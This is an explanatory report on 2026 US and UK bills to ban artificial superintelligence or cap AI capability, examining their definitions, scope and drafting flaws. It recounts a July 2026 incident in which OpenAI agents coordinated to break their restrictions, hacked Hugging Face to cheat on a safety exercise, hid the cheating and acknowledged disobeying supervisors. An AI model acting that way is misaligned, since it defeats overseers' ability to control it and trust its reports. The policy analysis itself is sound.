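# Laws to cap machine intelligence or ban superintelligence, and how they have been received

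## What a legal limit on machine intelligence is, and how the idea reached legislatures

A legal limit on machine intelligence is a law that forbids anyone to build or run an AI system above a stated level of ability. Most technology law governs how people use a product, or who pays for the harm it does, and leaves the maker free to improve it. Campaigners who fear that people could lose control of a sufficiently able system want legislators to restrict the ability itself, before the harm occurs. The idea reached two national legislatures in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. Neither bill was law in early December 2026.

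### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of "superintelligence", the word in both titles, usually start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses it to mean any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every human player does not meet this definition, because chess is only one domain. A system that did every intellectual job slightly better than a competent professional would probably not meet it either, because it would not greatly exceed human performance. Bostrom was writing for analysis and did not need to specify how much "greatly" is or list the domains, but someone drafting a criminal statute needs to do both.

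Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence and means a system that roughly matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Roll Call, in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), describes AGI as the still theoretical system that could equal human reasoning and superintelligence as whatever surpasses it. Companies and journalists use the terms less consistently. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, AGI already means systems "generally smarter than humans", which many readers would call superintelligence. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, sets the bar for superintelligence at outperforming the smartest humans. A system that beats the average person at most tasks, but not the best specialists, could therefore count as AGI, superintelligence or neither, depending on the definition.

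Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, usually means a system that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual fields, though each bill has its own legal definition. President Donald Trump has announced that he will call AI in general "superintelligence" because, as Roll Call quotes him, the word artificial "makes it sound fake". An American politician who praises superintelligence may therefore not mean the kind of system that Sanders and Casar would ban.

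### Caps, prohibitions, pauses and safety rules

The proposals called "the ban" or "the pause" differ a good deal in what they allow developers to do, though people argue about them as if they were one proposal.

A capability cap limits what an AI system may be able to do, regardless of who owns it or what it is for. OpenAI proposed one on 30 November 2026, but it wants AI companies to adopt the cap as a shared standard and did not ask for a statute. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer could keep training and selling stronger models up to the current limit, and could pass it after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to centre on whether people can still monitor what the model does. The limits would loosen as safety techniques and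 human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick alongside other evaluations. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A prohibition is a ban with no end date on building or running a defined class of system. The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute artificial superintelligence (ASI), according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. A developer could still build a powerful model for a purpose such as drug discovery if it stayed below the ASI threshold and had federal approval. But showing that a system was safe would not entitle the developer to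 cross that threshold; Congress would have to change the law. A prohibition on ASI is therefore also a capability cap that nobody plans to raise. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* identifies this as the point on which Sanders and OpenAI disagree.

The same bill contains a pause, which is a temporary halt that ends when stated conditions are met. It would apply to systems trained with more than a set amount of computation and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House text would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system during the pause, or deploying one that was not yet released. Developers could still sell models they had already released and train smaller ones. Casar stressed to reporters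 that the bill would not pause all AI.

A pause can also apply to data centers instead of models. Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March as S. 4214, concerns the construction of new data centers. A developer under a building moratorium could still train the most capable model that its existing machines allowed. Companies sometimes pause voluntarily as well and, unlike with a legal pause, decide for themselves when to resume. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety and security work. Republic World reports in *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks.

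Ordinary safety regulation requires developers to test, report, secure or insure their systems, and sometimes to obtain a licence, but it does not limit how capable those systems can be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this type of law in late November, including risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. In the United States, the pending *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed by LegiScan as H.R. 9925, would provide for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day. Under an earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a developer could build a model of any ability, including superintelligence, as long as it took part in a government testing program.

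The Sanders–Casar bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause, and a system of approvals to follow the pause, so an objection to one part may not apply to the others. Someone who thinks no court could ever identify a superintelligence has an argument against the ban but not against the pause, which depends on a count of computing operations. Someone who fears that a pause would let foreign rivals catch up might accept a ban on superintelligence alone. Casar told reporters that people in the tech industry had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, which is an objection of this second kind.

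### From open letters to bills

The first widely noticed demand was for a pause, and campaigners addressed it mainly to companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months to allow time to prepare. Later that year Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, went further in his essay *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, arguing that governments should set hard limits on the computation that goes into AI models so that nobody builds superhuman general-purpose AI.

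Some companies had written conditional halts into their own policies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted several of these promises when it announced Sanders and Casar's bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling" of new models if they outran its safeguards, and in 2025 Meta and OpenAI had made similar statements about stopping development. The office presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to their word. This is only partly right, because each company had promised to stop only until it judged that its safeguards had caught up, and none of the quoted promises amounts to a permanent ban.

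In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which defined artificial superintelligence but did not ban it. The definition was based partly on performance at or above the human level and partly on a capacity to escape human control. The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation program within 90 days of enactment. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Anyone who refused, or who deployed a system without taking part, would be fined at least $1 million a day.

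The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in government testing, but a developer whose model performed alarmingly could still release it. The bill defines "deploy" to include giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody, so the deployment ban would not cover a system that a company kept for its own use. The findings would go to Congress, and within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend a permanent framework, possibly with licensing. The program would also develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing ASI if it seemed likely to arise. Hawley and Blumenthal thus proposed to gather evidence while development continued and decide on limits later, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would halt development first and set the rules afterwards.

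On 22 October 2025, less than a month after S. 2938 was introduced, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it (the Statement's word is "buy-in"). The early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Well over 100,000 people have since signed.

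The prohibition would end only if both conditions were met. It would stand if scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely but most people still did not want it, or if the public was enthusiastic but scientists remained divided. The Statement sets no procedure for deciding whose agreement makes a scientific consensus, or whether a poll, a referendum or a parliamentary vote would count as buy-in. That vagueness matters little in a petition and may have helped people with very different politics to sign it. The Statement falls somewhere between a pause and a permanent prohibition, since it has conditions for ending but no expected end. The Sanders–Casar bill is stricter, because its sponsors describe the ban as permanent and offer no conditions for lifting it.

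By the time the bills appeared, their sponsors could point to actual failures of control. Sanders's office cited an episode in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) gained access to the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the restrictions on them. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The sponsors opened their announcement with this case. None of the agents was a superintelligence by Bostrom's standard, so the episode is evidence of how well a leading company supervises its current systems, and any conclusion about superintelligence has to be extrapolated from it.

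Sanders and Casar made that announcement on 3 September 2026 and published a short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, rather than a full text. Five days later Sobel presented his bill in London. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that the bill was drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and argued for the bill largely on grounds of national sovereignty. His bill defines the banned systems by their capacity to make human authorities ineffective, whereas the American bill defines them chiefly by comparison with human cognition. Both bills would restrict precursors (in the American bill, capabilities such as deceiving people or self-modification) as well as superintelligence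 itself, impose prison sentences, and commit the government to seek an international ban.

The American bill followed on 23 September. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the bill was unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans controlled and that had failed to agree on even much milder AI rules.

### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

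Four bills by then dealt with superintelligence by name. The Standard gives the numbers and committees of the two American bans.

| Bill | Sponsor | Introduced | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, with Blumenthal | 29 September 2025 | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Sobel | 8 September 2026 | Presented in the House of Commons |
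| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Sanders | 23 September 2026 | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Casar | 24 September 2026 | Referred to House Oversight Committee |

The American bills, including the FRONTIER Act and the data center moratorium, have very little time left. They expire unless both chambers pass them before the current two-year Congress, the 119th, ends at noon on 3 January 2027. To try again, a sponsor must reintroduce the bill in a later Congress, with a new number and a new committee referral, and may change its text.

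On 2 December 2026, Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech on the Senate floor. The declaration had no legal effect, since only the president can declare a national emergency, and no vote followed. Curi (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency*, reported that morning that Sanders plans to reintroduce the ban next year. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that he plans to do so in January, when the new Congress meets, and that the Senate bill had not moved since its referral in September.

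The new Congress will be friendlier because Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, and the majority decides which bills get a vote. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals. Sanders is set to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee, which will let him hold hearings on AI. But his bill went to the Commerce Committee, so unless the next version is sent to a different committee, another senator will decide whether it advances.

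Passing a superintelligence ban would be much harder than getting a hearing on one. Most contested bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Trump could veto a bill that passed, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds majority in each chamber. He has resisted calls for more oversight, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out even mandatory licensing of new models before release. The midterms have made a committee hearing on a ban fairly likely in 2027, but they have done much less to raise the chance that one becomes law while Trump is president.

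Sobel's British bill is a private member's bill, meaning that an MP introduced it rather than the government. Pinsent Masons says such bills very rarely become law because they compete for a few hours of debate and usually lack government support. Presenting a bill is only its formal first reading. MPs debate its principle at second reading, and a private member's bill falls if it has not completed its stages when the parliamentary session ends. No progress on Sobel's bill has been reported since September. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but no third national bill appears to have been introduced by early December.

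## Definitions that compare the machine with a human being

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it a crime to build a superintelligence. A system would count as one if it either outperformed human beings at intellectual work or was able to destroy or disempower humanity. The first test is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence, but it is hard to apply because people differ so much in ability.

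### How the wording changed in September 2026

Sanders and Casar described the definition in their 3 September summary and, in different words, in their 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted.

| Element | Summary, 3 September | Release, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
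| Modification | includes a system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level | no such wording |
| Danger | able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | able to "destroy or disempower humanity" |
| Example of disempowerment | "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | "overthrowing the federal government" |

Press accounts of the introduced text agree with the later version on the comparison test. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance "in most domains or tasks", and Cappelletti describes one that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Cappelletti writes that the danger test covers a system that could "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The summary has similar language about planning but does not mention destruction.

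The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" matters most. The summary's wording would have banned AGI, which only has to match people, under the name of superintelligence. A company that stopped at human level would have broken the law under that wording. Under the later wording, the permanent ban would not apply to it, though the bill's temporary pause still might. In practice, the two levels are close together. A program that does accounts as well as the median accountant does them better than half of all accountants, and probably faster than any of them. Whether the change exempts AGI from the permanent ban therefore depends on which people a court compares it with.

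Changing "a broad range" to "most domains" also narrows the ban. Twenty fields out of two hundred could be a broad range, but they could not be most of them. However, "most" is a proportion, so nobody can apply it without a list of all the domains.

The sponsors also dropped "undermining" the government as an example of disempowering humanity. Current systems can help with a disinformation campaign or a theft of state secrets, either of which could arguably undermine a government, but overthrowing one is far harder.

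It is less clear whether the bill still contains the phrase about easy modification. The release omits it, and neither Stan nor Cappelletti mentions it in describing the definition. That is only weak evidence that the sponsors removed it, since press releases and news stories often shorten definitions.

### Which human

The phrase "human cognitive performance" does not specify which human. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that on the day Sanders announced the bill, he described superintelligence in a post on X as "an artificial mind smarter than any human". That is a higher threshold than in the summary he published the same day, which required only that a machine match human performance. A judge would interpret the statute itself and probably give the post little weight.

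If the comparison is with the average adult, the bar is very low in any specialised field. Most adults cannot write software, translate Finnish or interpret an X-ray, so a model that did each at the level of a mediocre student would beat the average adult at all three. On this reading, a law that listed mostly professional subjects as its domains might ban some chatbots already on sale.

A definition based on competent professionals would compare the machine with programmers at programming and radiologists at reading X-rays. It would cover a system that could replace much of an office workforce, even if the system never did anything that humans can't. Campaigners who worry mainly about jobs might want the law to cover such a system, but people who fear a machine that nobody can control may not have it in mind.

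The best expert in each field would be a much higher standard, and closer to Sanders's "smarter than any human". That phrase can mean either more able overall than any one person or better than the best person in every subject. Nobody is a leading expert in more than a few subjects, so a system that ranked hundredth in the world in every subject would meet the first standard. It would not meet the second, because 99 people would still be better than it in each subject.

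There is also a case for comparing the machine with an organisation, since governments and companies would have to contain a dangerous system, and a large laboratory can do things that no individual scientist can. But a ban that applied only to systems that outperformed whole institutions would take effect at about the point when those institutions could no longer enforce it. An individual expert is probably the better comparison for a law meant to act early.

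Whichever person the drafters choose for the comparison, they would also have to specify that person's working conditions. A lawyer with a search engine and a week performs much better than the same lawyer working from memory for an hour. If the person may use AI tools, the legal limit would rise as better models are released. That might be sensible for a law meant to keep people in control, but a banned system could become legal simply because people had acquired better tools.

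### Which domains, and how many

"Cognitive" presumably excludes physical skills such as plumbing. It does not settle how finely to divide intellectual skills, and that can determine whether a system meets the definition. Suppose a system beats professionals at programming, mathematics and legal research, but loses to them at management, negotiation, teaching and laboratory science. It is ahead in three domains out of seven, which is not most. If a regulator instead splits programming into web development and computer security, and mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, the same system is ahead in six domains out of ten, and its developer has committed a crime.

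Counting tasks instead of domains, as the words "domains or tasks" seem to permit, makes this worse because the number of tasks has no natural limit. For example, every pair of languages is a separate translation task, so a good translation program could outperform humans at thousands of tasks without being able to do anything but translate.

"Most" presumably means more than half, far less than the "virtually all" in Bostrom's definition. The bill's descriptions also omit his requirement that the system "greatly" exceed people, so a small advantage is enough. A machine slightly better than people at 51 percent of domains and hopeless at the rest would legally be a superintelligence, though few researchers would call it one.

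Counting domains also treats them all as equally important. A developer could build a system that far outperformed people at computer intrusion, persuasion and AI research, and keep it legal under the comparison test by leaving it bad at many harmless subjects. Weighting the domains by how dangerous they are would prevent this, but the test would then measure danger more than intelligence, which the other half of the definition is already meant to do.

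### The danger test

The two tests are alternatives, so the bill could ban a system that meets the danger test but not the comparison test. For example, a system might be superb at breaking into computers, designing pathogens and planning long operations, but worse than an ordinary graduate at most other subjects. It would not exceed people across most domains, but the bill would still ban it if it could carry out a plan to disempower humanity. Conversely, a system might outperform professionals at most office work but have no realistic means of overthrowing anyone.

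This makes the danger test a useful safeguard against the miscounting described above. Applying it doesn't require choosing which human to compare the machine with or listing domains. It does require judging what the system could do in circumstances that have never arisen. A model on one disconnected computer could do far less harm than a million copies of it with money and internet access, and none of the descriptions specifies which setting to assume.

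"Plan and execute" also suggests that the system must be able to do both itself. A tool that helped terrorists design a weapon, but left them to build and use it, would then fall outside the test. Casar plainly wants to cover misuse too, since he warns in the release of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans". The bill partly addresses misuse through a separate category. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he also said on a press call that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", or AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

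The precursor category could be broader than the ban on superintelligence itself. A literal reading of "deceive humans" would cover a poker program that bluffs, unless the bill limits the category to advanced systems or more serious deception. It is also unclear how strictly the bill would treat this category. Casar spoke of a ban, but Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

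### Four test cases

Both wordings clearly exclude a chess engine, as Bostrom's definition does, because it has mastered only one domain. It also cannot overthrow a government. The definition would also exclude a program that predicts protein shapes better than any biologist, which fits Casar's hope that AI will still produce medical breakthroughs.

It is much harder to say whether the bill would ban GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, the day Sanders announced his bill, and NDTV reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it did qualify, the wording in that day's summary of the bill would have banned it on release. The later wording would ban it only if it surpassed people.

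However, OpenAI describes AGI as exceeding human level. A company that calls its model AGI in that sense comes close to admitting that the model outperforms humans, which would put it inside the later wording too. Brockman's claim was hedged and concerned a product he was launching, and it would not prove in court that the model outperforms humans. Executives would probably stop making such claims if they risked prison. Whether Astra exceeds people across most domains depends on which people it is compared with and which domains are listed, and a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each make reasonable choices that suited their case.

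A model might fall short of the definition when released but meet it after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) or after someone connects it to tools such as a web browser and software for running code. Under the 3 September wording, the original developer would already have built a superintelligence if the model could be modified easily. "Easily" could refer to cost, time or skill, and a change that takes a leading company's engineers an afternoon might be impossible for nearly everyone else. Adding tools may not count as modifying the model, since its weights stay the same, though the model and tools together may count as a new system.

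Without the modification phrase, the original model would be legal and whoever made the final change would be the offender. That seems fairer to the original developer, but a company could then train a model to just below the legal threshold and sell it with instructions for the last step. The phrase closes this loophole but makes developers responsible for what strangers might do. It also means that an unchanged model could become a superintelligence under the law, because a modification that is difficult this year may be easy next year.

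The last case is a thousand cooperating agents, none of them above human level alone. The July 2026 incident that Sanders cited is a partial precedent. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for an assignment in a safety exercise. They hid their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors.

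If a court looked at each agent separately, a group like this would pass the comparison test no matter what it could do together. If the court treated the group as one system, the result would again depend on what it was compared with. A thousand human-level agents working around the clock would outproduce any individual on work they can divide, such as searching a large program for flaws. They might do no better than one agent on a problem that needs a single good idea. Compared with an organisation of a thousand people, their only advantage might be speed.

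The danger test handles this case better, because a group could have the capacity to disempower people even if no member did. But the bill would still need to identify a developer. A company that deliberately assembles a thousand agents has arguably built a system. But in July the agents formed their collective without permission, so OpenAI had built the agents but not their shared plan. Agents from several companies could do the same, and then nobody would have built the group. A clause that treats interacting agents as one system would solve part of this, but the sponsors' public descriptions mention no such clause.

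### The definition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Risk Evaluation Act, a U.S. Senate bill (S. 2938), also compares machines with people, but it combines the elements differently. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exhibits, "or can easily be modified to exhibit, all of the characteristics" on a list. These include cognitive performance, the capacity to escape human control and, according to the unofficial legislative guide Congress Docket, long-term autonomous operation.

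The word "all" makes this definition narrower than the one Sanders and Casar use. An extremely able assistant that worked only when asked and could not evade its operators would not be a superintelligence under S. 2938, but the Sanders–Casar comparison test would ban it. A system expert in intrusion and pathogens but poor at most other things would also fall outside S. 2938, though the Sanders–Casar danger test would cover it. The S. 2938 definition is arguably closer to what campaigners fear, since it includes loss of control, but it is also easier to escape, because a developer needs to show only that one characteristic is missing.

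A rough definition is workable in S. 2938 because nobody would go to prison for building something that met it, and the bill's main duties apply to "advanced" systems, which are identified by training compute. The 3 September summary uses almost the same phrase about easy modification, so Sanders and Casar may have borrowed it from the earlier bill. The phrase helps officials decide what to watch under S. 2938, but in a criminal ban it could determine whether a developer had committed a serious offence.

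### The overbreadth objection

A law is overbroad if it forbids harmless conduct along with the harm that legislators want to prevent. The comparison test is open to this objection because it does not mention harm. A system that outperformed professionals in most fields and never did anything dangerous would still be illegal. It is also unclear which people and which fields the comparison covers, so a developer facing up to 20 years in prison would stay well below the line, and the law would deter a good deal of work that it did not prohibit.

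People who run open models, whose weights anyone can download, have particular reason to worry. The ban also covers acquiring and distributing a superintelligence, and Tom's Guide reports that individuals unconnected to a company could go to prison for reckless violations. A hobbyist who downloads and fine-tunes a model might therefore be at risk, and so might a website that hosts it. The compute threshold of 10^25 operations would not necessarily protect them, because Stan describes it as part of the temporary pause, not the permanent ban. The modification phrase would be worst for those who publish open models, because they cannot see what users do with the weights or recall them if somebody discovers a cheap way to improve them.

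S. 2938 also affects open models, but fewer of them. The bill's definition of "deploy" includes "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system", according to Congress.wiki. Congress Docket puts the threshold for an advanced system at more than 10^26 operations, which excludes anyone training a model at home.

The open-model objection is strong against the 3 September wording, which could outlaw a model that merely matched some unspecified human after some unspecified change. It is weaker against the 23 September wording. A hobbyist's model is far below the limit if the bill compares models with a leading expert, but a comparison with the average adult would be a serious problem for hobbyists and every AI company. Congress could remove much of the overbreadth by specifying in the bill which human it means.

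Supporters of the ban can reply that statutes often set a general standard and leave an agency to make it precise. The Clean Air Act requires air quality standards that protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety", and the Environmental Protection Agency sets the numerical limits for ozone and other pollutants. S. 2938 takes a similar approach to its compute threshold by letting the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition of an advanced system by rule, which takes effect if Congress approves it. The Department of Artificial Intelligence that Sanders and Casar want to create could publish a list of domains, the human standard for comparison and a pass mark, with advice from its scientific board. As the technology changed, the department could revise these faster than Congress could.

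Letting the department define superintelligence would be a good answer to the complaint that the bill's words are too general, but only if Congress explicitly gives it that power. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute just because it is reasonable, though they still respect a clear instruction from Congress that an agency should define a term. The sponsors' summaries say the department would enforce the prohibition but do not mention a power to define superintelligence. Even with that power, the department would need time to hire staff and write rules. In the meantime, large developers would be under the pause. Smaller ones could keep training, and if the ban was already in force, they would have only the statute's general words to guide them.

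An agency can also define a standard in a way that the lawmakers who wrote it would strongly oppose. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams. A department head who agreed with him could choose the most demanding human benchmark and the longest list of domains, so that no system ever qualified. Requiring Congress to approve each change, as S. 2938 does for its own threshold, would make this harder, but an outdated definition would stay in force whenever Congress was deadlocked.

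## Definitions based on the power to override human authorities

Clause 3 of Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines an ASI system as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The clause does not mention how intelligent a system is. Because the bill does not compare machines with people, a court would never have to decide which human or which domains to use as the standard.

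The fullest text is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May 2026. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped to write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI republished the bill on 7 September, the day before Sobel presented it (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). Pinsent Masons and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* both quote the September definition, which differs from the May one only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities", probably with no legal effect. The September version may have changed smaller details, including clause numbers and some faulty cross-references in the May draft.

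### What clause 3 covers

To meet the definition, a system must first be an AI system, which clause 2 describes as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. Nearly any program trained on data would meet this description. The system must also be able to cause serious damage to UK security, and that damage must result from its power over the listed authorities. Power over one of the four is presumably enough, though the draft joins them with "and".

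Parliament, the courts, the devolved governments and the Bank of England are not on the list. Clause 3 would probably not cover a trading system that could crash the pound, because the system might do the country great harm without overriding any of the four authorities.

"Circumvent" is the weakest of the five verbs, since ordinary criminals circumvent the police every day, so the requirement of serious damage to national security has to exclude most minor cases. British courts have seen similar wording in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which punishes unauthorised acts on computers that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to national security. A court applying that Act examines something a person has done, but under clause 3 it would have to decide what a machine could do. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as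 defining superintelligence by its outcomes, which is slightly misleading because no damage has to occur.

Clause 3 also covers systems that do not act on their own, so it is broader than its supporters' public case for it. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel argues that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" and not a weapon that a country could wield. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk* of autonomous swarms that no human can control. The head of MI5 had similarly warned that autonomous AI systems "may evade human oversight and control", and the Lords debated his warning in January (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Yet under clause 3, a perfectly obedient system would be an ASI system if a hostile state could use it to cripple the intelligence services. That may be sensible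 in a security law, since the damage would be the same whether or not the system acted on its own.

ControlAI had used a narrower definition in an earlier amendment, which Sobel proposed in the spring of 2026 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system would have to meet all three conditions. The definition helped to describe emergencies in which a minister could order data centers to shut down, and nobody would have gone to prison for building a system that met it. Operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it, and could have challenged an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Eleven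 MPs backed the amendment. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones later proposed a kill switch in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, but the government rejected the idea.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

It is hard to prove that an unfinished system will be able to neutralise the army, so the bill also restricts precursors, meaning things that bring a superintelligence closer. The bill describes each kind of precursor in general terms and lets the home secretary decide by regulation what falls under it, but it requires some items to be included from the start.

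The draft defines a precursor resource as a measurable and essential input to a process that materially contributes to building an ASI system. The home secretary would have to list compute as one, defined as capacity on chips designed or configured mainly to speed up AI work. That includes the processors in an AI data center and excludes most office computers. The draft sets no numerical threshold, and owning or renting compute would not be a crime. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their chips, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose.

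A precursor skill is an ability of the AI system itself in which greater proficiency is reasonably taken as a sign that a superintelligence is near. The draft requires the list to include four such skills.

| Skill | What the system can do independently | A legitimate use close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Gain unauthorised access to computers or networks | Testing a company's defences |
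| Human manipulation | Lead people into acts that foreseeably cause serious harm | Persuasive health messages |
| Acquiring money | Obtain or control enough money to buy services, staff or infrastructure | Automated trading |
| High-risk technology | Design, make, modify or procure dangerous technology | Designing a delivery drone |

The money and technology skills are very broad. A program that earns enough from trading shares to rent a server arguably has the money skill. The technology skill covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but also vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm", which would include any car. The manipulation skill is narrower, because the harm must be serious and the draft excludes opinions and other conduct protected by the right to free expression.

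Each of the four skills counts only if the system can use it independently, meaning that people do nothing of substance, only supply resources and access or carry out the system's instructions, or otherwise lack meaningful control over the main steps. A hacking assistant would probably qualify if it could find its own way into a network after an expert told it to get in, but it would not qualify if it needed the expert to choose each move. The test concerns what the system can do, so a company could not avoid it by supervising a model that would manage just as well alone.

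Under clause 7, anyone who intentionally does work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill counts as facilitating the development of a superintelligence, even if the result is nowhere near one. The offence carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. Clause 13 also requires the home secretary to prescribe precautions against these improvements, such as filtering hacking material out of the training data.

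An improvement is material under clause 13 if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. The regulations can specify tests and thresholds, but passing or failing them would not be conclusive. But this definition applies only "for the purposes of this section", and the draft leaves the phrase undefined in clause 7, where the life sentence applies. A court would probably apply the same definition there, though a defendant could argue that Parliament had chosen not to extend it.

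The third kind of precursor, an accelerant, is a research aim that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible if achieved. The draft's list of accelerants must include automated AI research, which means trying to enable AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research and development with "material autonomy". Examples in the draft include forming hypotheses, designing experiments, generating training data and designing AI chips. Pursuing this aim would be an offence even if the attempt failed.

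A system has material autonomy if it decides or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved these before each important stage. A model that writes thousands of lines of code to a researcher's plan lacks material autonomy, as does one that reruns the analysis in a published paper, because people have already chosen the method. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20 percent success at rerunning published analyses in 2024 to near the maximum score fifteen months later.

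This clause of the May draft contains faulty cross-references. The definition of material autonomy refers to "subsection (3)", which is the definition itself, instead of the subsection on automated research. Adding a new accelerant was evidently meant to require a vote in Parliament, as adding a new skill does, but the subsection that requires the vote also refers to itself. Read literally, the draft would let a minister add an accelerant without a vote. Elsewhere, the penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions refers to an offence under clause 13(7), but the offence is in clause 13(9). British judges can correct obvious drafting errors but are reluctant to do so against a defendant, so these errors would matter if they became law.

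### Does a better hacking score count as a material improvement?

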